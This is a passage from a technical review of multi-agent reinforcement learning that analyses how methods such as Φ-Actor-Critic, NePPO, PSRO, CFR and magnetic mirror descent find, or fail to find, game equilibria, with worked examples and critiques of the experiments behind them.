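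In simple_spread, a cooperative game where agents must cover several landmarks, Φ-Actor-Critic had the highest reward (−42, compared with −54 for the next best method), but its regret was 460. COMA, an older policy-gradient method with a centralised critic, had a regret of only 44 but a reward of −91. Low regret did not indicate a good outcome in this game, as with the deviation gain in earlier games.

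### Whether the method selects equilibria

Lee, Lelli and colleagues also ran three repeated two-player games, each lasting 25 rounds, and report that Φ-Actor-Critic reached the intended high-welfare equilibrium in all of them. For a single round, the payoffs show whether the outcome with the highest total is an equilibrium at all:

| Game | Best joint outcome | Payoff each | Gain from switching alone | Equilibrium? |
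|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Both hunt stag | 4 | none (4 falls to 3) | yes |
| Chicken | Both swerve | 3 | 1 | no |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 3 | 2 | no |

The Stag Hunt fits this description. Both of its pure equilibria have zero regret, and the welfare term favours the one with a payoff of 4 over the one with a payoff of 3.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Φ-Actor-Critic reached mutual cooperation. This is not a correlated equilibrium of a single round, because a player told to cooperate always gains by defecting. It is not one over a known number of rounds either, because even with correlated play, players would defect in the last round and therefore in every round before it. By the method's own measure, a player who cooperates with a cooperator has a regret of 2 in a single round, more than 13 times the limit. If the critic had estimated that regret accurately, the penalty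 would have kept growing until the agents defected.

The agents may have learned to reciprocate. If they could not tell which round it was, they could not plan to defect in the last one. Two tit-for-tat players would then each earn 75 over 25 rounds, while a player who always defected against tit-for-tat would earn 29. Cooperation would be stable among such policies, and a correct critic would estimate little regret because it would count the later punishment. Alternatively, the critic may have underestimated the gain from defecting, and the welfare term may then have led the agents to cooperate. QMIX, which trains on a joint value for the team and has no regret term, also reached mutual cooperation, so a team objective is enough by itself. Pairing a trained agent with one that always defects would help separate the two explanations, but Lee, Lelli and colleagues do not report such a test.

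A further problem in Chicken is that the method's regret measure, M, is not swap regret. Swap regret averages the gains and losses from a replacement over everything the other player does, while the method sets losses to zero before averaging. In the mediator's equilibrium above, a driver told to swerve gains 1 by going straight if the other swerves and loses 1 otherwise, so its swap regret is zero. Its M would be 1/3, more than twice the limit. If the same driver always swerves and the other never does, M is zero for both. Lee, Lelli and colleagues argue that the limit discourages such one-sided outcomes because the yielding agent's regret is high, but here that agent would fall from 1 to 0 by switching. They describe the outcome in Chicken as balanced, but that description fits both taking turns at swerving, which would leave no regret, and both drivers always swerving, which would break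 the limit in a single round.

The evidence that regret stayed low in Harvest comes from the same critic that guided training. The policies learn to make the critic's regret estimates small, and they can do so partly by moving to behaviour that it misjudges. The direct test from the opening section, which trains a new policy for one agent while the others stay frozen, would not depend on the critic.

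The regret limit's contribution is also unclear. Lee, Lelli and colleagues removed it only in simple_tag, where reward fell from 12.6 ± 7.3 to 10.9 ± 7.2 and regret rose from 482 ± 21 to 510 ± 28. Removing the tendency to favour regretted actions had a larger effect on regret, which then averaged 1,933 with a standard deviation of 2,007, but reward stayed the same. None of the ablations removed the welfare term. In Guo and colleagues' open Harvest, a common reward raised PPO's return more than sixfold without any regret limit.

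A method that openly changes the payoffs avoids the question of which equilibrium it has selected. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* proposes one such method, DRIVE, in which agents exchange messages about their rewards and adjust their own accordingly. With the payoffs above, a defector and its victim swap payoffs, so the defector gets 0 and the victim gets 5. Cooperating is then the best choice whatever the other player does. The scheme depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly, and it makes cooperation an equilibrium only of the altered game.

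Φ-Actor-Critic is more accurately described as maximising welfare with a penalty on estimated regret than as selecting an equilibrium. In Harvest the two could coincide, if Guo and colleagues are right that restraint pays when everyone else is restrained. To show that they do, one would have to train a new agent against the already trained ones and find that it cannot earn more by behaving differently, including by firing the beam. Perolat and colleagues found that late in training, agents that used the beam earned more than those that did not, however many others used it, although the group as a whole did best when seven of the twelve did not use it.

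## Games where independent learners never settle

In most of the games so far, learners came to rest somewhere, even if it was a poor place to stop. Some games have an equilibrium that gradient learners cannot stay near. In a small example, player 1 chooses a number x, player 2 chooses a number y, and the payoffs are

u₁ = −x²/2 + 2xy  and  u₂ = −y²/2 + 2xy

Player 1's slope is 2y − x, so its best response is x = 2y. Player 2's best response is y = 2x. Both hold only at x = y = 0, so the origin is the only Nash equilibrium. A player who moves a distance s from the origin while the other stays there lowers its own payoff by s²/2.

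Suppose the players start near the origin, at x = y = 0.1. Both slopes are 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1, so both numbers rise. With a step of 0.1 times the slope, each update multiplies x and y by 1.1. They reach 0.26 after 10 updates and 11.7 after 50, and never stop growing. Neither player would gain by moving away from the origin on its own, but the two move at the same time, and each one's move makes a further move worthwhile for the other.

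In this game, both players gain by moving away from the origin together, since each earns 1.5s² at x = y = s. If the rules kept both numbers between −1 and 1, the learners would stop at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which are equilibria of the restricted game where each player earns 1.5. The Stag Hunt's mixed equilibrium repels learners in the same way. So a repelling equilibrium does no harm if it is a poor one and the learners can settle somewhere better. It matters more in games where they have nowhere else to settle.

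### The Jacobian test

Whether an equilibrium attracts or repels gradient learners depends on how each player's slope changes near it. The table of these changes is the Jacobian. For the game above, it is the same everywhere:

| | when x rises by 1 | when y rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Change in player 1's slope** | −1 | +2 |
| **Change in player 2's slope** | +2 | −1 |

The eigenvalues of this table are the rates at which particular displacements from equilibrium grow or shrink. The sum x + y grows at rate 1 and the difference x − y shrinks at rate 3, so the eigenvalues are 1 and −3. An equilibrium attracts learners who take small steps if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. If even one has a positive real part, nearly all of them leave. In this game, only pairs that start exactly on the line x + y = 0 reach the origin.

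Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, analyse gradient learning with this test for any number of players. (They work with costs instead of payoffs, which reverses the signs.) With two players who each choose one number, let −a and −d be the effects of the players' own numbers on their slopes, and b and c the effects of the other player's number. The equilibrium attracts learners exactly when

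ad > bc

At an ordinary equilibrium, a and d are positive, because otherwise a player could gain by moving alone. The cross effects b and c do not affect whether a point is an equilibrium, but they determine whether gradient learners can find it. In the game above, ad is 1 and bc is 4.

Since −a and −d sum to a negative number, the eigenvalues cannot both be positive. The same argument holds for more players, so apart from borderline cases every equilibrium either attracts learners or is a saddle, with some directions leading in and others leading out. Mazumdar et al. prove that players who start at random reach a given saddle with probability zero, even if they start arbitrarily close to it and compute their gradients exactly. Unbiased noise in the gradients doesn't change this result.

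In two-player zero-sum games the cross effects have opposite signs, so bc is never positive and every ordinary equilibrium attracts learners. In potential games b equals c, and learners climb the potential function, so they cannot cycle. But they avoid equilibria that are saddles of that function, as in the game above, where Φ = −x²/2 − y²/2 + 2xy.

The test also shows that learners can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. Take

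u₁ = −(3/2)x² − 2xy  and  u₂ = y²/2 + 2xy

At the origin, player 2 earns 0 and would gain y²/2 by moving to any other y if player 1 stayed put. Yet both eigenvalues are −1, so the origin attracts. If player 2 moves to a small positive y, player 1's slope becomes negative and x falls towards −2y/3. Player 2's slope is then y − 4y/3, which is negative, so player 2 moves back. It never collects the gain because player 1 adjusts too quickly. A training curve would look stable in this game, and only a test with player 1 frozen would reveal that player 2 can gain by deviating. Mazumdar and his co-authors show that zero-sum games can also have attracting points that are not Nash equilibria.

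Gradient learners in general games may also never settle. The same paper points out that the gradient dynamics of a two-player game can form the Van der Pol oscillator, a textbook system that ends in a repeating loop, and that those of a three-player game can form the Lorenz system, a textbook case of chaos.

### How often this happens in linear-quadratic games

Examples built by hand don't show how common the problem is. Researchers have studied that mostly in linear-quadratic games, in which several players push on one physical system. The state z is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and it evolves as

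z(t + 1) = A·z(t) + B₁·u₁(t) + B₂·u₂(t)

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' controls. Each player pays a quadratic cost at every step, for the distance of the state from zero and for its own effort. A policy is a table of numbers Kᵢ that turns the state into a control, uᵢ = −Kᵢz, and policy gradient adjusts those numbers. With a single player, Maryam Fazel and colleagues proved in 2018 that policy gradient reaches the best policy.

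Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) studied what happens with more players in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*. They first proved that the players' gradients are all zero only at a Nash equilibrium. This rules out false resting points like the one in the last example but leaves open whether the learners come to rest.

The experiment had two players with one control each and a state of two numbers, which gives four policy parameters in total. Player 1 cared almost entirely about the second number in the state, while player 2 cared mainly about the first. For each setting of the cost and control parameters, the researchers drew 1,000 random matrices A with entries between 0 and 1, found an equilibrium of each game with a numerical solver, and computed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there.

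Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that gradient learners would almost surely avoid. When player 2's control acted only on the second number, the share was at least 5% in every setting tested. The paper also reports a sweep over how strongly player 2's control acts on the first number, which found no such games. The two results are hard to reconcile, because that sweep includes zero, where player 2's control acts only on the second number and the other sweeps found at least 5%.

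The 25% figure comes from the worst setting in one hand-chosen family of games, so it is not an estimate for games in general. It also includes games in which the one equilibrium the solver found repels learners. Linear-quadratic games can have several equilibria, and nobody knows general conditions that rule this out, so learners in some of these games might have settled at a different one.

Mazumdar and colleagues then ran policy gradient in two of the games, starting within 0.25 of the equilibrium. In both, the players moved away from the equilibrium and ended in a repeating loop. Runs from different starting points ended in the same loop. In some simpler games where play cycles, the average of the players' strategies over time equals the equilibrium, but in these two games it did not.

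Learning can appear to converge for a while before this happens. With signs reversed to match payoffs, the eigenvalues in the first game were −10.88, −2.02, +0.21 and +0.06, so the players move quickly toward the equilibrium in two directions and slowly away from it in the other two. At the step size used, 0.05, a displacement in the fastest outward direction takes about 66 updates to double. Smaller steps would slow the drift but not remove it.

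### When policy gradient does converge there

Later work has found several conditions that restore convergence, and each one rules out something that Mazumdar and colleagues' games allowed.

One reason independent learners may never settle is that their interests are opposed. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proves convergence for three methods with nested updates, in which one player optimises against the other's current policy before the other takes its next step. These methods require the players to take turns in a fixed pattern, which independent learners don't do.

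Another is randomness in the system itself. Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium...*, add random disturbances to the state, fix the number of steps per game, and prove that natural policy gradient then converges to the Nash equilibrium from any starting point, provided the disturbances are large enough relative to the other quantities in the game. This is consistent with the earlier result that noise doesn't help, because noise in the gradient estimates leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, whereas disturbances to the state change the gradients themselves.

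Symmetry between the players can also make independent learners converge. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (Plank and Zhang, 2026) studies games in which each player controls and observes only its own state. In one example, players want to stay close to each other. Player i is penalized for its own effort and for its squared distance from every other player j, with weight ωᵢⱼ. If ωᵢⱼ equals ωⱼᵢ for every pair, the game is a potential game, and independent policy gradient reaches an equilibrium from any starting point. The error shrinks by a constant factor per update, and the total computation grows linearly with the number of players.

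Real players are rarely so symmetric. Plank and Zhang measure the asymmetry as

C = max over players i of Σⱼ |ωᵢⱼ − ωⱼᵢ|

Suppose drone 1 gives weight 1.0 to staying near each of two other drones. Those two each give weight 0.8 to staying near drone 1, and they give each other equal weight. C is then 0.4. A version of policy gradient that keeps the policies within set bounds still converges, but to an approximate equilibrium, where the possible gain from deviating grows in proportion to C. These results cover games in which the players affect each other only through their costs, so they do not apply to games like Mazumdar and colleagues', in which the players act on the same state.

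Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, allow a shared state but replace gradient updates with repeated model fitting. Each player acts as if it were alone. It fits a simple model of how the state responds to its own control, computes the best policy for that model, follows that policy with some random exploration for a while, and then fits a new model. The model is wrong because it leaves out the other players, but their behaviour affects the state and therefore the fitted parameters. In effect, each player computes a noisy best response to the others' previous policies.

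Chu and colleagues prove that the players reach the Nash equilibrium if repeatedly applying their best responses would converge by itself. This condition fails in the first example of this section, where the best responses x = 2y and y = 2x double the distance from the origin at each step. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, the players could oscillate indefinitely when the equilibrium was not globally stable.

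Best responses can also fail where gradients succeed. If player 2's payoff in that example were −y²/2 − 2xy, the eigenvalues would be −1 ± 2i. Gradient learners would spiral in to the origin, but repeated best responses would spiral out, because each full swap still doubles the distance from the origin.

### Guiding the learners with a model

Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, stabilise policy gradient by adding a penalty to each player's cost, with weight ρ, for departing from a guidance policy. In a linear-quadratic game, this can be any policy that keeps the system under control, even if it isn't an equilibrium. The penalty adds to each player's own effect on its slope, the a and d in the test above. They prove that if ρ is large enough, the changed game has an equilibrium that attracts gradient learners who start near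 it.

The drawback is that the learners settle at an equilibrium of the changed game. Li and colleagues bound its distance from the true equilibrium. The new equilibrium is roughly a weighted average of the guidance and the true equilibrium, with the guidance counting more as the weight ρ grows, plus an error that depends on how strongly the players interact. In a game where plain policy gradient cycled, a weight of only 0.001 was enough for the players to settle close to the true equilibrium, even when the guidance was deliberately wrong. Larger weights moved them further towards the guidance. Li and colleagues conclude that the best weight is the smallest one that makes the players settle.

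That advice does not hold in every game. In the x and y example, suppose the guidance tells both players to choose 0.1, when the true equilibrium is 0. If player 1 has a penalty of (ρ/2)(x − 0.1)² and player 2 has a matching one, the learners settle at 0.1ρ/(ρ − 1) whenever ρ is above 1. That is 1.1 when ρ is 1.1, 0.2 when ρ is 2, and 0.11 when ρ is 10. A weight of 1.1, barely enough to make the learners settle, magnifies the error in the guidance elevenfold, so a larger weight is better here.

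Outside linear-quadratic games, a usable guidance policy is hard to find, so Li and colleagues build one during training. From each sampled state, they run the current policies briefly, for 10 or 20 steps in their experiments. They then approximate the game along that path by a linear-quadratic one, solve it, and use the first action of the solution as guidance. The weight on this guidance can fall as training goes on, so that ordinary policy gradient does the final refinement.

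Li and colleagues tested their guided method on three cars merging into one lane and on a six-player basketball formation. For the same computing time, it earned higher total rewards, with less variation, than IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG. In the merging task, one of IPPO's cars got stuck. The trained networks choose an action in under 2 milliseconds, while a classical solver needed about 49 milliseconds for the cars and 640 for the basketball game. Total reward doesn't measure how close the players are to an equilibrium, but Li and colleagues say they used it because the exact equilibria are too hard to compute. The method also requires a differentiable model of the game.

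### A game in which best responses form a cycle

Learners can also fail to settle in a game with only four outcomes. The experiments in *NePPO* use a family of such games with a parameter α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.4 the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2: B1 | Player 2: B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A1** | 1, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.7 |
| **Player 1: A2** | −0.1, 1.45 | 0.4, 0.8 |

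At A1/B1, player 2 gains by switching to B2, which raises its payoff from 0.2 to 0.7. Against B2, player 1 does better with A2 (0.4 instead of 0.2). Against A2, player 2 does better with B1 (1.45 instead of 0.8). Against B1, player 1 does better with A1 (1 instead of −0.1), which returns the players to A1/B1. In every cell, one player gains by switching, so no pure equilibrium exists.

The only equilibrium is mixed. Let p be the probability that player 1 plays A2, and q the probability that player 2 plays B2. Each player's mixture must make the other indifferent between its two actions:

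- Player 2 earns 0.2 + 1.25p from B1 and 0.7 + 0.1p from B2. These are equal when p = 10/23, or about 0.43.
- Player 1 earns 1 − 0.8q from A1 and 0.5q − 0.1 from A2. These are equal when q = 11/13, or about 0.85.

Player 1's slope in p is 1.3q − 1.1, and player 2's slope in q is 0.5 − 1.15p. Neither slope depends on the player's own probability, so neither player is pulled back towards its equilibrium mixture. In the Jacobian test, a and d are zero and the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, about ±1.22i. Mazumdar and colleagues' division into attracting equilibria and saddles doesn't cover borderline cases like this one. With infinitely small steps, the pair circles the equilibrium without spiralling in or out.

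Steps of finite size make this worse, because each one follows a straight line off the circle. With a step of 0.1 times the slope, one loop takes about 52 updates and increases the distance from equilibrium by nearly half. The growth stops only when a probability reaches 0 or 1. After that, the players keep looping, and player 2 repeatedly returns to playing B2 with probability 1.

Independent PPO never settled in this game, or when α was 0.6 or 0.8. The best responses form this cycle whenever α is above 1/3.

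### Learning a shared potential function

NePPO (near-potential policy optimization) replaces the players' separate goals with a single shared one. If a game has a potential function Φ, the designer can train all the agents to maximise it together, and the result is an equilibrium of the original game. Most games don't have a potential function, but Plank and Zhang's asymmetric games have an approximate one, also called a near-potential function. When a player changes its policy in these games, the change in its own payoff differs from the change in Φ by at most a small amount.

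Finding a function that fits this well for every possible set of policies is very hard. The central idea of NePPO is that the fit matters only around the point where the agents end up. Let π be the solution of the cooperative game in which everyone is paid Φ, so that no agent can raise Φ by changing only its own policy. Let Jᵢ be agent i's real payoff. For each agent, find the policy that maximises Jᵢ while the others keep playing π, and compute

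Fᵢ = [Φ at π − Φ after i's deviation] + [Jᵢ after i's deviation − Jᵢ at π]

The second bracket is agent i's deviation gain, and the first is never negative because π already solves the cooperative game. Each Fᵢ is therefore at least as large as agent i's deviation gain. So if no Fᵢ exceeds ε, π is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original game, which is the paper's main theorem. The theorem holds even if the original game is not a potential game.

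The algorithm looks for a function Φ that makes the largest Fᵢ small. Φ has adjustable parameters w, and each iteration goes through these steps:

1. Choose a random direction, and create two versions of Φ by shifting w slightly forwards and slightly backwards along it.
2. For each version, train all the agents together to maximise it, starting from the current policies. The experiments use HAPPO for this.
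3. For each version and each agent, freeze the other agents and train that agent with PPO on its own real reward. This gives its approximate best response.
4. Play games with these policies to estimate every Fᵢ, and combine them into one number close to the largest.
5. Compare the two numbers, and move w towards the version with the smaller one.

The algorithm only compares two values because an exact gradient would have to pass through the whole training process in steps 2 and 3.

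At α = 0, the payoffs for A1/B1, A1/B2, A2/B1 and A2/B2 are (1, 1), (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1.75) and (0, 2). Player 1 always prefers A1, and player 2's best reply is B1, so A1/B1 is the equilibrium. MAPPO, which here maximises the sum of the payoffs, converges to A2/B1, where player 1 could gain 0.5 by switching. If Φ is a weighted sum of the two payoffs, A1/B1 maximises it when player 1's weight is above 0.6. NePPO learned a weight of about 0.75, so its agents play A1/B1 and earn a total of 2, compared with 2.25 for MAPPO.

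### What NePPO achieved

For the full family of games, the experiments compared the deviation gains of three methods:

| α | IPPO | MAPPO | NePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.800 | 0.000 |
| 0.4 | did not converge | 1.100 | 0.036 |
| 0.6 | did not converge | 1.400 | 0.052 |
| 0.8 | did not converge | 1.700 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.011 | not available | 0.000 |

IPPO found the exact equilibrium at α = 0 and 0.2, where player 1 prefers A1 whatever player 2 does and the best responses don't cycle. NePPO can't improve on IPPO in such games. At α = 1 the game is matching pennies, and in equilibrium both players choose each action half the time. An untrained network also plays roughly this way, so IPPO's low figure there probably comes more from its starting point than from learning.

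The real improvement is in the middle rows, but the comparison with MAPPO favors NePPO. MAPPO maximizes total payoff, so a large deviation gain is expected from it. The potential function in this test, −(p − p₀)² − (q − q₀)², was also very simple. NePPO learned the two numbers p₀ and q₀, and the cooperative solution is always p = p₀ and q = q₀, so the algorithm was searching directly for the two equilibrium probabilities.

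NePPO didn't quite find the mixed equilibria, and the first bracket of Fᵢ may be the reason. At a mixed equilibrium, a player's best response can be a pure action far from its mixture, and the formula counts that distance as a loss in Φ even though the player gains nothing by deviating. If the best responses are always pure, minimizing the largest Fᵢ at α = 0.4 gives p ≈ 0.24 and q ≈ 0.85, whereas p is 0.43 at the equilibrium. Player 2's deviation gain at the minimizing point is about 0.034, close to the 0.036 in the table. The same calculation gives 0.044 at α = 0.6 and 0.022 at α = 0.8, against reported values of 0.052 and 0.034. So part of NePPO's remaining error probably comes from its objective, and longer training would not remove it.

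The larger test was Simple World Comm, a simulated chase with six agents, in which some collect food and avoid being tagged by the others. One chaser can see all its targets and send messages to the other chasers. Φ was a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, and a small network set the weights according to the current state. The researchers measured deviation gains with the test from the opening section, using PPO to train each agent's deviation. The largest gain was 11.1 for NePPO, 23.9 for IPPO and 51.8 for MAPPO. MADDPG did not train stably.

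NePPO halved the gain relative to IPPO, but 11.1 is still far from zero, and it is hard to judge how large that is without the agents' total rewards. The paper reports one number per method, with no spread between runs. The figures are lower bounds, as they always are with this test.

The algorithm has not been proved to converge. The theorem guarantees a near-equilibrium if the search finds a Φ with small Fᵢ and the training in steps 2 and 3 solves its problems, but neither is certain. The algorithm also requires heavy computation. With six agents, every iteration involves two cooperative training problems and twelve best-response problems, whereas IPPO trains the agents once. In Simple World Comm, the researchers ran each solver for only one update per iteration, and the deviation gain rose before it fell. They report no running times.

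The designer can also choose the form of Φ to favour some equilibria over others. The experiments did not test this, and the choice would rarely matter in the simple family, where most games have only one equilibrium.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Results from complexity theory suggest that no method will find a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed in the 2000s that computing a Nash equilibrium from a payoff table is PPAD-complete, and later work extended this to tables with only two players. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, and solving one is like finding the end of a path that starts at a known point and must end somewhere, in a network too large to search. PPAD-complete problems are at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and nobody knows a method that solves any of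 them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Finding a good equilibrium is harder still. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium that gives the players at least a given payoff. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is therefore also NP-hard. The difficulty comes from requiring the players to act independently. If they can follow a shared signal, as in Chicken, a linear program finds the best equilibrium for a two-player payoff table.

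That workaround mostly fails once a game has many states. Yorulmaz and colleagues review two results from 2023. In discounted Markov games, it is PPAD-hard to compute a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players' joint behaviour depends only on the current state. In games with a fixed number of steps, it is PPAD-hard for independent learners to guarantee that none of them ends up with substantial regret.

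Their 2026 result, the limit on polynomial-time methods from the opening section, applies even when policies can depend on more than the current state. It concerns equilibria that mix a limited number of policies, which is what learners produce if they play a limited number of episodes. It holds for any discount factor, assuming that PPAD-complete problems take close to exponential time. They also show that, for a fixed discount factor, the problem is not much harder than this limit implies. Rewards far in the future then hardly count, so an algorithm can cut the game off after a moderate number of steps. Their learners then need quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the game's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

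These results all concern the worst case as games grow. Small games can be easy to solve, like the one at α = 0.4, whose mixed equilibrium took two lines of algebra. But a learning rule that quickly reached an equilibrium in every game would also give a fast way to solve PPAD-complete problems. If no fast method for those problems exists, every learning rule, including NePPO, fails or takes impractically long in some games. Two-player zero-sum payoff tables are the main exception, because a linear program finds an equilibrium of any such table in polynomial time.

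## Poker-like games: policy gradient against equilibrium solvers

Two-player zero-sum games suit equilibrium search best, because it hardly matters which equilibrium the search finds. Every finite game of this kind has a value V. Player 1 has a policy that earns at least V on average against any opponent, and player 2 has a policy that holds player 1 to at most V on average.

Suppose a two-player zero-sum game with value V has two equilibria, and player 1 uses its policy from one while player 2 uses its policy from the other. Player 1's policy guarantees it at least V and player 2's holds player 1 to at most V, so player 1 earns exactly V. Neither player can gain by switching, so the mismatched pair is also an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, two hunters who follow different equilibria earn −5 and 3. With three or more players, mixing equilibria this way may not produce an equilibrium,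 even if the payoffs still add up to zero.

A learner in a two-player zero-sum game can simply aim for low exploitability, which researchers often average over the two sides. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, an exploitability of 1 means some opponent would win every game against the learner.

These games are difficult because some information is hidden, such as private cards or simultaneous moves. A poker player who bets only with strong hands reveals their strength by betting, so good policies usually have to be random.

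### Why self-play cycles in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose a policy plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, and learns against a copy of itself. Paper earns 0.1 on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.1, so the policy shifts towards paper. Scissors then becomes the best move, and later rock does.

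As in the cyclic game of the previous section, the loops also widen. The natural-gradient update multiplies each move's probability by e^(η × its payoff), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The three payoffs always add up to zero, so the multipliers alone would leave the product of the three probabilities unchanged. But the rescaling divides each probability by a number slightly above 1, so the product falls with every update. The product is largest at the equilibrium, so the policy keeps moving outwards. With η = 0.1, a loop near the equilibrium takes about 109 updates and ends about 20% further out. Eventually the policy plays almost only one move at a time, which makes it nearly as exploitable as a policy can be.

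### Three families of equilibrium solvers

Researchers built three families of methods to avoid these cycles.

Fictitious play trains a best response to the average of all earlier policies instead of to the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first policy plays rock, the next plays paper. The best response to an equal mixture of the two is paper again, and scissors becomes the best response once paper is common enough. The best responses keep rotating, but their average approaches equal shares of rock, paper and scissors. To play the average, a player picks one past policy at random before each game and uses it for the whole game. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) trains neural networks to approximate both the best response and the average.

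Double oracle keeps a list of policies and a table of how they score against each other. It computes an equilibrium of this table, finds a best response to it, and adds that response to the list. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, it adds paper, then scissors, and then stops, because nothing beats an equal mixture of the three. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a version of double oracle that trains each best response by deep reinforcement learning and estimates the table by playing games.

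Larger games may need very long lists of policies. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves a worst-case result for versions of PSRO that choose opponents using only the scores among policies already listed. A rule that used the whole game's payoffs would avoid the problem, but nobody has those payoffs in a large game.

Filling in the table also takes a lot of computation. With twenty policies per player there are 400 pairings, and playing 1,000 games for each takes 400,000 games. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, identify these games as the main contributor to PSRO's running time. Their method avoids the games and keeps only a limited number of strategies.

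Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) treats every situation that a player can tell apart as a small decision problem of its own. In each one, it repeats three steps:

1. Work out what each action would earn under the current policies, weighted by how likely the deal and the opponent are to lead there.
2. Add the difference between that and the policy's own average to a running total, the action's regret.
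3. Play each action with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals.

The average policy converges to an equilibrium because the game is zero-sum. Suppose neither player could have earned more than ε extra per game with any single fixed policy. Player 1's best response to player 2's average policy then earns at most ε more than player 1 actually earned, and the same holds for player 2. One player's earnings are the other's losses, so the actual earnings cancel when the two bounds are added, and the two best responses together gain at most 2ε. In general-sum games the earnings do not cancel, and no-regret learners reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

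CFR and its variant CFR+, which never lets a regret total fall below zero, are the standard solvers for games small enough to store every situation in a table. CFR is harder to combine with neural networks because sampling games makes the regret estimates very noisy. ESCHER removes this noise by collecting part of its data with a fixed, uniformly random policy, but that policy may rarely visit the situations that matter.

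In all three families, the guarantee applies to an average or mixture of many policies, not to the latest one, so getting a single network to play with takes extra work.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Magnetic mirror descent takes a simpler approach. In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022), Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues write the update as

new policy = the π that maximises E[q(a)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, current policy)

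Here q(a) is the value of action a, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The middle term pulls the policy, with strength α, towards a fixed reference ρ, called the magnet. If the magnet is the uniform distribution, this pull is the same as an entropy bonus. The last term limits the size of the step.

In rock-paper-scissors, the pull makes the policies spiral inward instead of outward. With a step size η of 0.1 and a pull strength α of 0.05, each loop ends about 30% closer to the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, the spiral goes inward only if α exceeds roughly a sixth of η, so a larger step needs a stronger pull. Sokota and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges exponentially fast in any two-player zero-sum payoff table if the step is small enough relative to α.

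However, the policy converges to an equilibrium of the altered game, in which players are also rewarded for randomness. This doesn't change the equilibrium of plain rock-paper-scissors, which is already uniform. But if a win with rock pays 2, the equilibrium is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. With α = 0.2 and a uniform magnet, the players settle at 28.9% rock, 48.7% paper and 22.4% scissors, and an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.065 per game.

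To reach the true equilibrium, one can gradually weaken the pull toward the magnet policy or move the magnet slowly after the current policy. In four small games, with policies stored in tables, both versions matched or beat CFR, though CFR+ did best. On two larger games, Sokota and colleagues added the magnetic mirror descent update to PPO and compared it with ordinary PPO and NFSP. Magnetic mirror descent had by far the lowest estimated exploitability, and PPO's exploitability did not reliably fall with more training.

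### The policy gradient hypothesis

PPO already does the same three things: it raises expected reward, its entropy bonus pulls the policy towards uniform play, and clipping limits the step. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) therefore suspected that PPO had looked weak because earlier researchers had tuned it badly. They hypothesized that well-tuned policy gradient methods do at least as well as the neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR.

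Testing this required games that are large but still allow an exact calculation of exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast code for five such games. One is Liar's Dice, in which players bid on dice they cannot all see. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex, a connection game, in which the opponent's moves are hidden. The games have between 6 and 27 million distinguishable situations, compared with 936 in Leduc poker, a common earlier test.

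They compared seven algorithms:

- NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER represented fictitious play, double oracle and CFR.
- PPO, magnetic mirror descent and phasic policy gradient (a relative of PPO) were the generic policy gradient methods.
- R-NaD, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, also pulls towards a reference policy but uses a less common update.

Each algorithm was run on each game with 50 random settings and three seeds per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. The five best settings for each algorithm and game were then rerun with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. Scoring the settings on new seeds keeps lucky runs in the first round from inflating the final scores.

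The three generic policy gradient methods did best and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD came close in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive, and PSRO rarely was. In four of the five games, the median PSRO setting had an exploitability of about 1, the worst possible. Allowing PSRO 20 times as many games to train each best response made it worse, probably because the fixed budget of 10 million steps then covers fewer best responses.

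The size of the entropy bonus mattered a great deal. The best coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven widely used libraries are between 0 and 0.01, so PPO would have failed with default settings.

The result concerns methods that use neural networks and learn from sampled play. If a table fits in memory and the rules are known, CFR is still extremely accurate. Rudolph and colleagues also ran the exact, tabular solvers for 512 iterations:

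| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
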